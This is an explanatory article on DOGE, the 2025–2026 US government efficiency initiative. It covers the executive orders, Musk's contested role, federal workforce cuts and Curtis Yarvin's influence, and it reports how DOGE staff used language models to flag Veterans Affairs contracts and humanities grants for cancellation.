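# DOGE as a test of AI-assisted, CEO-style government in 2025

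## What was DOGE, and who was in charge of it?

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a United States federal government initiative that ran from 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term as president, to 4 July 2026. Its staff cancelled contracts and grants, pressed agencies to cut jobs and took control of government computer systems. Despite its name, it was never a cabinet department, which only Congress can create. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, led it in practice until May 2025, although the White House told the courts that he was not in charge.

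Some observers saw DOGE as an experiment in CEO-style government, in which one executive can hire, fire and spend at will, and legislators, courts and career officials have little or no power to veto those decisions. The writer Curtis Yarvin had long argued for such a system, and several commentators saw DOGE as the start of it. DOGE's staff also drew attention for using large language models to help choose what to cut. These are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produce text in response to written instructions (prompts). How much can be learned from DOGE about CEO-style government or the use of AI in government depends on what powers DOGE had and who held them, and the official documents on this are hard to reconcile with what people did.

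### What the executive orders set up

Trump created DOGE through Executive Order 14158, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service. This unit of technologists had worked since 2014 inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The order moved it out of OMB, made it a separate unit of the Executive Office of the President, and gave it an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff. Within the service, Trump set up a US DOGE Service Temporary Organization, under the same administrator, to pursue an 18-month agenda and close on 4 July 2026. The rest of DOGE consisted of teams in the agencies. Each agency head had thirty days to form a team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer,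 a human resources specialist and a lawyer, and had to consult the administrator in choosing them.

The executive order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software. Its most important clause required agency heads to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. Trump also set aside any earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, where he had the power to amend them. He could not set aside statutes, so Congress's privacy and security laws still applied. It is still uncertain whether DOGE staff followed the rules. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that auditors who looked at six agencies could not establish the extent of DOGE's access, partly because agencies withheld records. Two of the six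 disputed the auditors' right to investigate at all.

Later orders extended DOGE's remit from software to staff and spending. Executive Order 14210 (11 February 2025) told agencies to prepare for large layoffs and to leave a vacancy unfilled if the DOGE team lead thought it should be, unless the agency head decided otherwise. Executive Order 14222, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 26 February. It gave each agency head thirty days to review existing contracts and grants in consultation with the team lead, and to end or renegotiate them where the law permitted, starting with money for educational institutions and foreign entities. Agencies also had to build a system in which the employee approving a payment entered a short written justification, and the agency head could pause any payment that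 lacked one. Team leads sent the DOGE administrator a monthly report on contracting. The order covered only discretionary spending and exempted direct assistance to individuals, the military, law enforcement and immigration enforcement, so it didn't apply to most of the federal budget.

In both spending and staffing, then, the agency head kept the formal power to decide. On paper, DOGE was a network of advisers with very broad access to agencies' computer systems. Its central staff was not large. In *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, identified 206 members who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. The old Digital Service had reported 230 staff in August 2024. But GAO's count leaves out team members who worked only at agencies, and ten agencies did not supply the requested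 records in time, so nobody outside the administration knows the full number.

### Musk's role

Trump and his government's lawyers gave different accounts of Elon Musk's role in DOGE. On 19 February 2025 Trump told an audience of investors that he had "put a man named Elon Musk in charge", and on 4 March he told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Government lawyers filed a declaration in which Joshua Fisher, director of the White House Office of Administration, stated that Musk was a senior adviser to the president and neither an employee of the DOGE Service nor its administrator. The White House denied that Musk was making decisions. On 25 February it announced that Amy Gleason was acting administrator. The same day its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Trump had tasked Musk with overseeing the DOGE effort while others helped to run it day to day. At a hearing three days later the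 government's counsel could not name anyone who had held Gleason's post before her. *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, a judge's opinion published by FindLaw, sets out these events.

Steve Davis, a lieutenant of Musk's, may also have led DOGE. He held the title of senior adviser in the DOGE Service, and a DOGE official testified that Davis had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organisation before Gleason took office. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, told Congress in June 2025 that Davis had led the DOGE Service. GAO counts Gleason, Davis, Musk and Vought as leaders. Gleason had formal authority over the staff, and Vought's job included working with agencies on plans to reorganise.

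Musk did have some of a chief executive's powers. On the afternoon of 22 February he posted on X, his social media platform, that all federal employees would shortly have to account for their past week's work, and that failure to reply would count as resignation. The email went out within three hours. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), DOGE staff obtained the highest level of access to the computer systems and control over payments. When two security officials tried to keep DOGE staff out of classified areas, Musk reportedly telephoned to demand entry, and both officials were soon put on administrative leave. The judge also cited a press account in which DOGE staff blocked payments for programmes that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted to keep. Control of the systems gave DOGE much of the power that executives in a company get from formal authority, because people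 who could close accounts and stop payments had less need of the right to sign orders.

Musk held no office that entitled him to dismiss an agency's staff or sign its contracts. As a "special government employee", a temporary position, he could serve no more than 130 days in a year. His authority came from Trump, who told reporters that Musk "answers to me", and it weakened wherever Trump's other appointees pushed back. After the email about the week's work, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agency leaders that their staff did not have to reply, and some agency heads told their staff not to. The Department of Agriculture and the agency that safeguards nuclear weapons had to reverse dismissals of essential employees whom DOGE had reportedly removed. Courts could halt Musk's projects, and Congress kept its power over the budget. If anyone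 was the chief executive, it was Trump, and Musk was probably closer to a corporate turnaround specialist with the owner's backing.

Twenty-six current and recently dismissed USAID workers went to court to challenge the legality of Musk's position. The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs "officers", people who exercise significant authority under federal law in a continuing position. The president must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them, unless Congress has passed a law allowing a simpler appointment for a lesser post. The government did not claim that Musk had been appointed in either way, so the case depended on whether he had nonetheless acted as an officer.

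On 18 March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal district judge in Maryland, ruled that Musk had probably exercised the powers of a federal officer without being properly appointed. Chuang concluded that Musk in effect led DOGE, despite Gleason's title (Government Executive, 2025). The constitutional finding rested on two decisions, closing USAID's headquarters for good and taking down its website, for which the government could produce no approval from anyone. The only people with a known connection to those decisions were DOGE staff and Musk, who had boasted online of "feeding USAID to the wood chipper". The finding did not extend to the suspensions, layoffs and contract terminations, because documents showed that Rubio, his deputy at USAID Peter Marocco or other senior officials had probably taken or approved them, and a proper officer's approval generally cures the defect.

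Ten days later an appeals court suspended Chuang's injunction. The majority in the Fourth Circuit's *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* (2025) accepted that Musk was involved but held that the workers also had to show that he directed the two decisions and that no USAID official approved them. The majority found that social media posts and news reports did not establish this. On the evidence so far, it thought Musk was likely an adviser carrying out the president's policy. The Hill reported the ruling under the headline *Appeals court enables Musk to resume cuts at USAID*.

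The two courts disagreed more about how to interpret the missing paperwork than about what happened. Chuang treated the lack of any signed approval as a sign that Musk had decided alone, while the appeals judges wanted positive proof. Musk's testimony might settle the question, but in March 2026 the same appeals court voted two to one to temporarily block the workers from questioning him under oath, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026). The claim that Musk led DOGE in practice is well supported, mainly by Trump's statements. The finding that Musk needed Senate confirmation is preliminary, and the judges who reviewed it thought it was probably wrong.

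### How the workforce shrank

The administration froze most hiring and used three methods to remove existing employees. The gentlest was an offer of "deferred resignation". From 28 January 2025, employees could agree to resign or retire by 30 September and stop working in the meantime while keeping full salary and benefits. Agencies approved 144,000 people for this in the first half of 2025, according to the February 2026 edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*.

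The second method was to dismiss probationary workers, who are generally in their first year or two after joining the government or becoming a manager. OPM required agencies to identify which of these workers they should not keep. Two district courts ordered about twenty agencies to reinstate such workers, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 a court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff, and the government appealed. Formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, abolish the post. Courts paused these too, and in November 2025 Congress voided the layoffs that agencies had begun since 1 October and barred new ones until the end of January.

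The June 2026 edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* has the best official figures for the result. Across 22 large agencies, the civilian workforce fell from 2,268,585 at the end of December 2024 to 2,012,614 in early January 2026, a net loss of nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3 per cent. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. The Department of Education shrank by 45.6 per cent and Homeland Security by less than 1 per cent. USAID sent GAO no data, but OPM's records show that it shrank from 4,895 employees to 258.

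Few of these departures were outright dismissals. About 129,000 of those who left took deferred resignation, while agencies dismissed roughly 6,700 employees on probation and formally laid off 6,300. The largest group, about 172,500, consisted of other retirements and resignations, many of which would have happened in any year. Some of the remaining departures were only loosely voluntary, since people were weighing an offer against the threat of layoffs. *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, lists pressure campaigns among the causes and puts the net fall at about 220,000 between January and November 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* reports 386,826 departures, close to GAO's count for roughly the same year.

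None of these figures isolates DOGE's share, and the 256,000 reflects what the whole administration did in 2025, so Musk's team should not be credited or blamed for all of it. Trump issued the orders, OPM wrote the guidance, agencies carried it out, and Vought's budget office worked with them on reorganisation plans. DOGE's role is easiest to see at OPM, where its people arrived on the first day and locked senior career officials out of workforce databases, and at USAID, where a DOGE team member sent out layoff notices that Marocco had authorised.

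### From the first targets to the formal end

At a campaign rally in October 2024, Musk said that DOGE could cut "at least" $2 trillion from federal spending. That was more than the 2023 discretionary budget, the part of federal spending that Congress sets each year. By the first cabinet meeting of February 2025, he had lowered the figure to $1 trillion, about 15 per cent of the budget. In April he said DOGE had cut $150 billion so far, which fact-checkers disputed. Auditors later found errors and gaps in DOGE's published savings.

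Musk left at the end of May 2025, about 130 days after the inauguration, and Davis left the same month. In June, Musk and Trump fell out publicly over the administration's tax and spending bill. Vought described DOGE as becoming institutionalised, and in November, when news reports said DOGE no longer operated as a central body, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, backed that description. *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026) also dates the shutdown to late 2025. DOGE's savings page, the Wall of Receipts, fits this timing. It lists no terminations after October 2025, and DOGE last updated it on 1 January 2026, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

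The temporary organisation expired on schedule on 4 July 2026, and a post on an official DOGE account announced the end of its formal mission. Trump's order set no end date for the wider DOGE Service or for the teams in the agencies, so GAO thinks some of the work may continue. On 5 July, WTOP News' *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026) reported OMB's statement that the government would not publish a final account of DOGE's savings or workforce cuts.

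## Did DOGE carry out Curtis Yarvin's plan for the civil service?

Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer and blogger, argued from 2008 that a change to CEO-style government would have to begin with retiring the whole civil service. He later named the idea RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". When DOGE began pushing federal workers out in early 2025, several commentators concluded that Musk was carrying out Yarvin's plan. They often failed to distinguish three claims. The first, that DOGE resembled RAGE, is partly true. There is some evidence for the second, that Yarvin had influenced the people behind DOGE, and almost none for the third, that those people were following his plan.

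### What Yarvin proposed

Yarvin started blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. His central claim is that elected politicians do not really govern the United States. In his account, universities decide what counts as sound policy, the press persuades the public to accept it, and permanent officials carry it out. He calls the universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thinks they enforce a shared creed. He believes voters cannot remove the Cathedral by changing the party in office, because it has no leader.

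Yarvin described his remedy, a "reset", in Unqualified Reservations' *OL8* (2008). Every politician and official would leave office at once, except for the security forces and essential technical staff. Those leaving would receive thanks, an amnesty for any crimes committed in office and a pension large enough to retire on. He predicted that nine in ten civil servants would accept an offer to retire the next day on full pay. He proposed these generous terms because he thought a regime with a comfortable way out would be less likely to fight.

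Yarvin said the reset had to happen in a single step, because he thought gradual change would only draw its supporters into ordinary politics. He also said the new permanent government could not employ or reward anyone who had helped bring it about, so that nobody would join for personal gain. His example was England, where he wanted to restore the Stuart monarchy under a prince of Liechtenstein, whom he likened to a chief executive.

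The same month, in Unqualified Reservations' *OL9* (2008), Yarvin extended the reset beyond the government. The state would nationalise the press, universities, foundations and charities, then retire their staff and sell their assets. Former Harvard employees could found a new college but not call it Harvard. He considered a milder version, in which the state would only stop funding universities and deferring to them, but rejected it because it would take just as much power to impose and would leave his opponents' networks intact.

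Yarvin wanted to change the regime, as The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* points out, so he thought a mass retirement on full pensions was worth the expense. He was not trying to save money in either essay.

The acronym came four years later, in Yarvin's 2012 talk "How to Reboot the US Government". *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* (Prokop, 2022) includes an image from the talk. Yarvin said that year that Americans who wanted to change their government would have to get over their "dictator phobia". The idea soon had admirers in the technology industry. In March 2014 a Google engineer, Justine Tunney, posted a petition on the White House website to retire all government employees on full pensions, hand administration to the tech industry and make Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, "CEO of America" (Pein, 2014, reprinted in China Heritage's *Contra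 Trump*).

Two later pieces look more like DOGE. In one, from early 2021, Yarvin imagined a revolt that installs a monarch from the private sector, the "master of not one but two groundbreaking companies". The monarch's West Coast followers know nothing about government, but this doesn't slow them down. Musk ran both Tesla and SpaceX, which helps explain why readers returned to this passage in 2025.

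In *The butterfly revolution* (Gray Mirror, 2022), Yarvin imagined a second Trump presidency. Trump would be chairman of the board and choose an experienced executive as CEO, whom he could dismiss. The CEO would run the executive branch without interference from Congress or the courts. Before the election, Trump's supporters would have built a complete replacement government, which would take office all at once with powers like those of the Allied occupation authorities in Germany and Japan in 1945. Yarvin added that none of this would happen, because Trump lacked the nerve and was too old.

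### The commentators' case

Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, Brewminate republished an article that listed Musk's promised spending cuts among measures that resembled Yarvin's proposals. About three weeks into Trump's term, Gil Duran went further in The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, calling DOGE "just a rebranded version of RAGE". He matched Yarvin's writings with Musk's actions under five headings: a CEO who bypasses Congress, a purge of officials, an army of loyalists, the dismantling of institutions and control of the media. Waleed Shahid's *The Real Deep State* similarly argues that Musk was carrying out a version of the 2022 essay "step by step" by taking over payment systems and personnel offices.

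Duran and Shahid were right that Musk's position was unusual and that Yarvin had described something like it. But their evidence is only that DOGE resembled Yarvin's plan, and some of the parallels don't match Yarvin's texts. Shahid describes Yarvin's method as a slow takeover of the state's infrastructure by someone who doesn't want to win elections, but Yarvin insisted on taking over in a single step, and his 2022 scenario begins with winning a presidential election. Under the heading on media, Duran relies on Musk's purchase of Twitter, which happened more than two years before DOGE existed. Duran also concedes that Yarvin wanted experienced, educated recruits, whereas Musk's chief lieutenants were very young men who had never worked in government.

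### How far DOGE resembled RAGE

| | Yarvin's proposal | DOGE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace the regime | Officially, modernise software and cut spending and staff |
| Scope | Nearly all civilian officials, plus the press, universities and charities | Contracts, grants and jobs; the whole administration's policies reduced staff at 22 large agencies by 11.3 per cent |
| Departing staff | Amnesty and a pension large enough to retire on | Full pay until 30 September for those who agreed to leave; layoffs or dismissal for some others |
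| What comes next | New institutions that do the old ones' work better | Mostly the same agencies with fewer people |
| Control of the executive | In the 2022 version, Trump can dismiss the CEO, and Congress and the courts cannot interfere | Musk depended on Trump; courts, Congress and cabinet members could block him |

The closest match to Yarvin's plan is the deferred resignation offer. According to Outside the Beltway's *What We Know So Far About The OPM "Buy Out"*, it was open to full-time federal employees across the executive branch, with exceptions including military personnel, postal workers and immigration enforcement staff. It resembles Yarvin's 2008 proposal but was much less generous, offering about eight months' salary instead of a lifelong pension. Less than 6 per cent of the workforce at the large agencies left this way, while Yarvin had predicted that nine in ten would leave.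 The low take-up does little to refute his prediction, since few people could retire on eight months' pay.

The tone also differed from Yarvin's plan. Yarvin wanted officials to leave with "no hard feelings", partly so that they would not resist, but Musk told them to account for their week's work or be treated as having resigned.

Musk's relationship with Trump also fits the 2022 essay fairly well. Trump chose a businessman, praised him in public and could drop him at any time. But Yarvin's CEO commands the whole executive branch, so agency heads could not have told staff to ignore him, as some did with Musk. A news report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *2:00PM Water Cooler 2/24/2025* (2025) described the dispute over Musk's weekly-work email as the start of a power struggle with Trump's agency heads.

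The biggest difference between DOGE's cuts and Yarvin's plan is that about two million civil servants kept their jobs. Yarvin saw no value in partial cuts, though most reformers would consider an 11 per cent cut a large step towards a smaller government. In 2008 he wrote that "you can't restore 36% of the Stuarts". USAID, which lost nearly all its staff, came closest to his model, but it was one agency, and DOGE had no new institution ready to do its work. In passages Duran quotes from the 2022 essay, Yarvin wrote that the new regime must be able to run every institution it kept and must perform the real functions of those it dismantled.

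### Did Yarvin influence the people involved?

The best evidence is a May 2025 *Washington Post* article by Jamison and Dwoskin, *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*. They spoke to two people who had advised DOGE. One said Yarvin had given "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE was trying to do, and used Yarvin's own term in speaking of the need to weaken "the cathedral". One of the advisers called it an "open secret" that everyone in policymaking roles had read him. Both said his writings encouraged some of Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of a larger ideological project.

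Testimony from two advisers who knew the leaders' thinking is stronger evidence than a resemblance between Yarvin's plan and DOGE's actions. But it all comes from one article, and at least one of the advisers is anonymous. The Bulwark's account of DOGE staff reading Yarvin quotes the same article, so it adds no independent confirmation. People could also have read Yarvin, and even borrowed his words, while doing only what they would have done anyway.

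There were also personal links. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in Yarvin's software company, calls Yarvin a friend. Two people familiar with DOGE's formation said Andreessen helped recruit its staff. Peter Thiel's firm was another early investor, and Thiel once employed JD Vance. Yarvin says he met Vance during that period, before Vance went into politics.

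The clearest statement on record came from Vance, who mentioned Yarvin by name on a podcast in September 2021, while running for the Senate. He then advised Trump to "fire every single mid-level bureaucrat" in a second term and "replace them with our people". He said Trump should defy the courts if they objected. Vance was vice president by 2025, so at least one person near the top of the administration had taken up the idea of a mass dismissal and connected it with Yarvin. But Vance did not run DOGE, and his version differed from Yarvin's 2008 plan, because giving the jobs to "our people" is the kind of reward for supporters that Yarvin had ruled out. Yarvin has since told the *New York Times* that accounts of his relationship with Vance are "definitely overstated".

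Yarvin told Jamison and Dwoskin that he and Musk had never met. Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a 'Tragedy'* calls Yarvin a "close associate" of Musk, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Yarvin has reasons to distance himself from an unpopular project, so his denial is not conclusive, but nobody has produced evidence of a meeting. Yarvin could also have influenced Musk without meeting him, through Musk's friends or staff.

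The most plausible explanation seems to be The Bulwark's, that Yarvin created a "permission structure", a set of reasons that let people in Silicon Valley support things they would once have found embarrassing or extreme. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism interviewed by Jamison and Dwoskin, thinks DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin but holds him partly responsible for it because he spent years building a justification.

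### Was there a plan, and was it his?

No document has come to light that shows DOGE drew on Yarvin's plan. One of the *Post*'s sources rejected the idea that Trump, Musk, Vance and others had sat down to put Yarvin's ideas into effect, and said instead that "Yarvin is the brain". That remark is evidence of influence, perhaps a great deal of it, but not of a plan. The distinctive steps of Yarvin's plan are also missing, since nobody trained a replacement government before the election or took full power in a single move.

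Musk also had a more recent model in his own takeover of Twitter. After he bought the company in October 2022, he dismissed or drove out most of its staff within months. That November he emailed the remaining employees under the heading "A Fork in the Road", asking them to commit to an "extremely hardcore" workplace or leave with severance pay. The government's January 2025 email offering deferred resignation was headed "Fork in the Road". Steve Davis, who helped to run DOGE, had worked on the cuts at Twitter. Yarvin's 2008 remark resembles the federal offer in substance, but the Twitter cuts are clearly the better explanation for this part of DOGE because they match it in wording, sequence and personnel.

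In Argentina, President Javier Milei had been cutting ministries and public jobs since December 2023, and in July 2024 he created a ministry of deregulation. Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump first named to lead DOGE alongside Musk, publicly called for cuts in Milei's style. The United States had also invited businessmen to look for waste and paid officials to leave before DOGE. In the early 1980s Ronald Reagan asked a panel of business executives under J. Peter Grace to find waste in the government, and it produced more than two thousand recommendations, many of which needed Congress to act. Bill Clinton's "reinventing government" programme of the 1990s cut more than 250,000 federal jobs, partly through buyouts that Congress had authorised.

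These precedents do less to explain DOGE's readiness to act without Congress. Conservative lawyers had provided grounds for some of such action long before. According to the "unitary executive" theory, the Constitution gives the president all executive power and therefore control over everyone who exercises it, including the power to dismiss them. The Bulwark treats the constitutional argument in Yarvin's 2022 essay as a simplified version of this theory. Project 2025, a programme for a second Trump term organised by the Heritage Foundation, called for much tighter presidential control of the civil service. Vought, Trump's budget director, wrote one of its chapters. Duran himself names Project 2025 as a partner in the same effort, which makes it harder to credit Yarvin with the result.

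Musk's own outlook may matter more than any of these. In an interview for a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the writers Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff discuss "Muskism" as a subject in its own right, including the leverage Musk gains over governments by building infrastructure they need. On this view, DOGE could have grown out of how Musk runs companies and deals with states, and he would not have needed a political theorist to suggest it.

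### Yarvin's verdict on DOGE

Yarvin was soon disappointed. In his March 2025 essay "Barbarians and Mandarins", he gave the administration a C-minus for its first six weeks. Two openly hostile pieces quote the essay at length, The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025) and emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen*. He approved of running the government from the Oval Office, and called the conversion of the US Digital Service into DOGE a "gold standard" for turning existing institutions to new uses. But he thought Trump's team had taken enough power to provoke its opponents without taking enough to defeat them. He saw newcomers who wanted to destroy things and Washington veterans who wanted to run them, and thought neither group had a plan. He still wanted a "complete reboot", as thorough as the denazification of Germany. Kofman reports in *Curtis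 Yarvin's Plot Against America* that Yarvin dismissed the whole episode as a "vibes coup".

In his interviews with Jamison and Dwoskin, Yarvin criticised the firings and funding freezes at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He would have tried to win scientists over with more money and simpler grant applications. In the March essay he asked why anyone would close the Department of Education when a new regime could use it to remake the schools. He also disliked DOGE's focus on saving money. These objections are consistent with wanting to capture the state rather than shrink it.

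Yarvin's claim that DOGE did not test his idea is fair on the question of scale. He had said since 2008 that half-measures would fail, and in 2022 that Trump would not attempt the full plan, so he did not invent this objection after DOGE ran into trouble. DOGE cannot show what would happen if a ruler with absolute power replaced the entire government. But if only a complete seizure of power counts as a test, nobody can try the idea safely, and a partial attempt could not count against it by failing or in its favour by succeeding.

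Some of his other complaints fit less well with what he had written before. In 2008 he thought a new regime should need public support only once, to take power, and should then stop managing opinion. By March 2025 he was arguing that a monarch unwilling to resort to genocide had to win people's loyalty. In his 2021 scenario the outsiders' ignorance of government was no obstacle, but in 2025 he considered inexperienced "barbarians" half the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* contrasts his early speculations, in which he tried to avoid the horrors of twentieth-century dictatorship, with his later support for a populist strongman. Danielle Allen, a Harvard political philosopher who debated Yarvin, doubts that he is "a reliable witness to his own views". She blames DOGE's failures on his theory rather than on how others applied it. That goes too far, because DOGE for the most part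 wasn't applying his theory.

DOGE bears on one part of Yarvin's theory, how the ruler is chosen. Yarvin once wrote that finding a benevolent dictator, keeping him benevolent and replacing him with another was "an engineering problem". In 2022 he proposed that voters elect Trump and that Trump pick an experienced executive. Roughly that happened in 2024 and 2025, though Yarvin compared the result to chimpanzees performing Wagner.

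## What did DOGE's AI tools do, and how well did they work?

DOGE's staff mainly used AI to sort long lists. Trump's thirty-day deadline for reviewing contracts and grants left little time to read them, and a language model can label thousands of documents in the time an official needs to read a few. In the two best-documented cases, DOGE employees wrote short instructions, had a model apply them to all of an agency's contracts or grants, and passed on a list of candidates for cancellation. The tools were fast, but many of their labels were wrong. Officials at one agency seem to have ignored most of the recommendations, while at the other DOGE overrode the official who objected.

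### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and relies on private companies for much of their support work. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who founded the e-commerce company Gumroad, began working there for DOGE on 17 March 2025. He had no experience of health care or government and no formal training in AI. The next day, he finished the first version of a script, written with the help of AI, to find "munchable" contracts, his term for those the department could do without. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

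The script ran each contract through an older OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract number and total value, then to label the contract munchable or not and give a reason. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contained little more than summary information. Other OpenAI models could already take in more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use one the department had already contracted for.

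The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica traced the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and to the model picking out unrelated numbers. Lavingia could have avoided both problems by taking the values from USASpending, a public database.

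The criteria for cutting contracts were vague. Lavingia's prompt told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag "soft services" and work that the department's own staff could easily do. Nearly all of the model's explanations included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". On that basis it flagged internet connections for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also labelled as munchable a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model had extracted none of the facts it was meant to find in that contract, and the label rested on an assumption that the contract covered administrative support.

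The model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA employees could supposedly do the work themselves. It had no information about whether the department had enough staff, and Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze kept the department from adding more. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, pointed out that some of these services are cheaper to contract out, and that doing them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

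Changes to the prompt also pushed the model toward flagging more contracts. Lavingia thought one set of clarifications probably came after a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag.

The damage depended on how people used the list. Lavingia said he gave it to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top, that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that staff corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said department employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. But other employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some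 had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list, including contracts to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments and to analyse blood samples for a research project. The true number may be higher, because the department would not release details of what it had cancelled, even to Democrats in Congress who asked. But officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, so at least 1,400 of the flagged contracts must still have been in place at that point. This supports the department's claim that it did not simply follow the script's recommendations, but it does not show that the reviews were careful or that the two dozen contracts would have been kept without the script.

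Lavingia was unusually open about his work. He published the code in late March, with Musk's approval, so that others could inspect and improve it. DOGE fired him after he talked to a magazine about his job.

### Grants for the humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a small federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support scholarship, archives, museums and public education. Outside experts, staff and a council of private citizens assess grant applications before the chairman decides which to fund. The agency had hardly ever cancelled a grant before early April 2025, when DOGE cancelled more than 1,400, worth over $100 million.

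Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, and the DOGE employees involved had to testify under oath. These documents and testimony form the most complete public record of DOGE using AI to make cuts. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events in detail.

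NEH's own staff made the first selection. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. The staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, by how closely it touched on these subjects. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

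Fox marked for cancellation all the grants that NEH's staff had flagged as DEI, according to a list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs. He also used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 short descriptions with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

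One description was of "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes. It said the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and added the tag "#DEI". The explanation summarises the project fairly but gives no reason to connect it with DEI, and at about 175 characters it exceeds the length limit. Fox copied answers like this word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel.

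ChatGPT's reasons for flagging an edition of ancient Roman laws, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany were equally weak. Other answers were reasonable replies to Fox's question. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but not a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war.

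Nobody told NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox to say that a project should keep its funding if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name at the bottom. Fox had earlier warned McDonald of "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied none and that the warning was a tactic to speed things up.

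It is hard to say how many grants were lost because of ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a grant was cancelled if ChatGPT classified it as DEI-related. McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants with a DEI label, apparently including those that NEH's staff had flagged. But DOGE also cancelled several hundred grants without the label, and she found that it did so because they dated from Joe Biden's presidency. Only about forty Biden-era grants survived. Even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes, many of the same projects would probably have lost their funding.

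### The ruling on the humanities grants

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had penalised projects for views it thought they expressed and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to decide what to cut.
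- Congress had given DOGE no authority to cancel NEH's grants, whatever its reasons.

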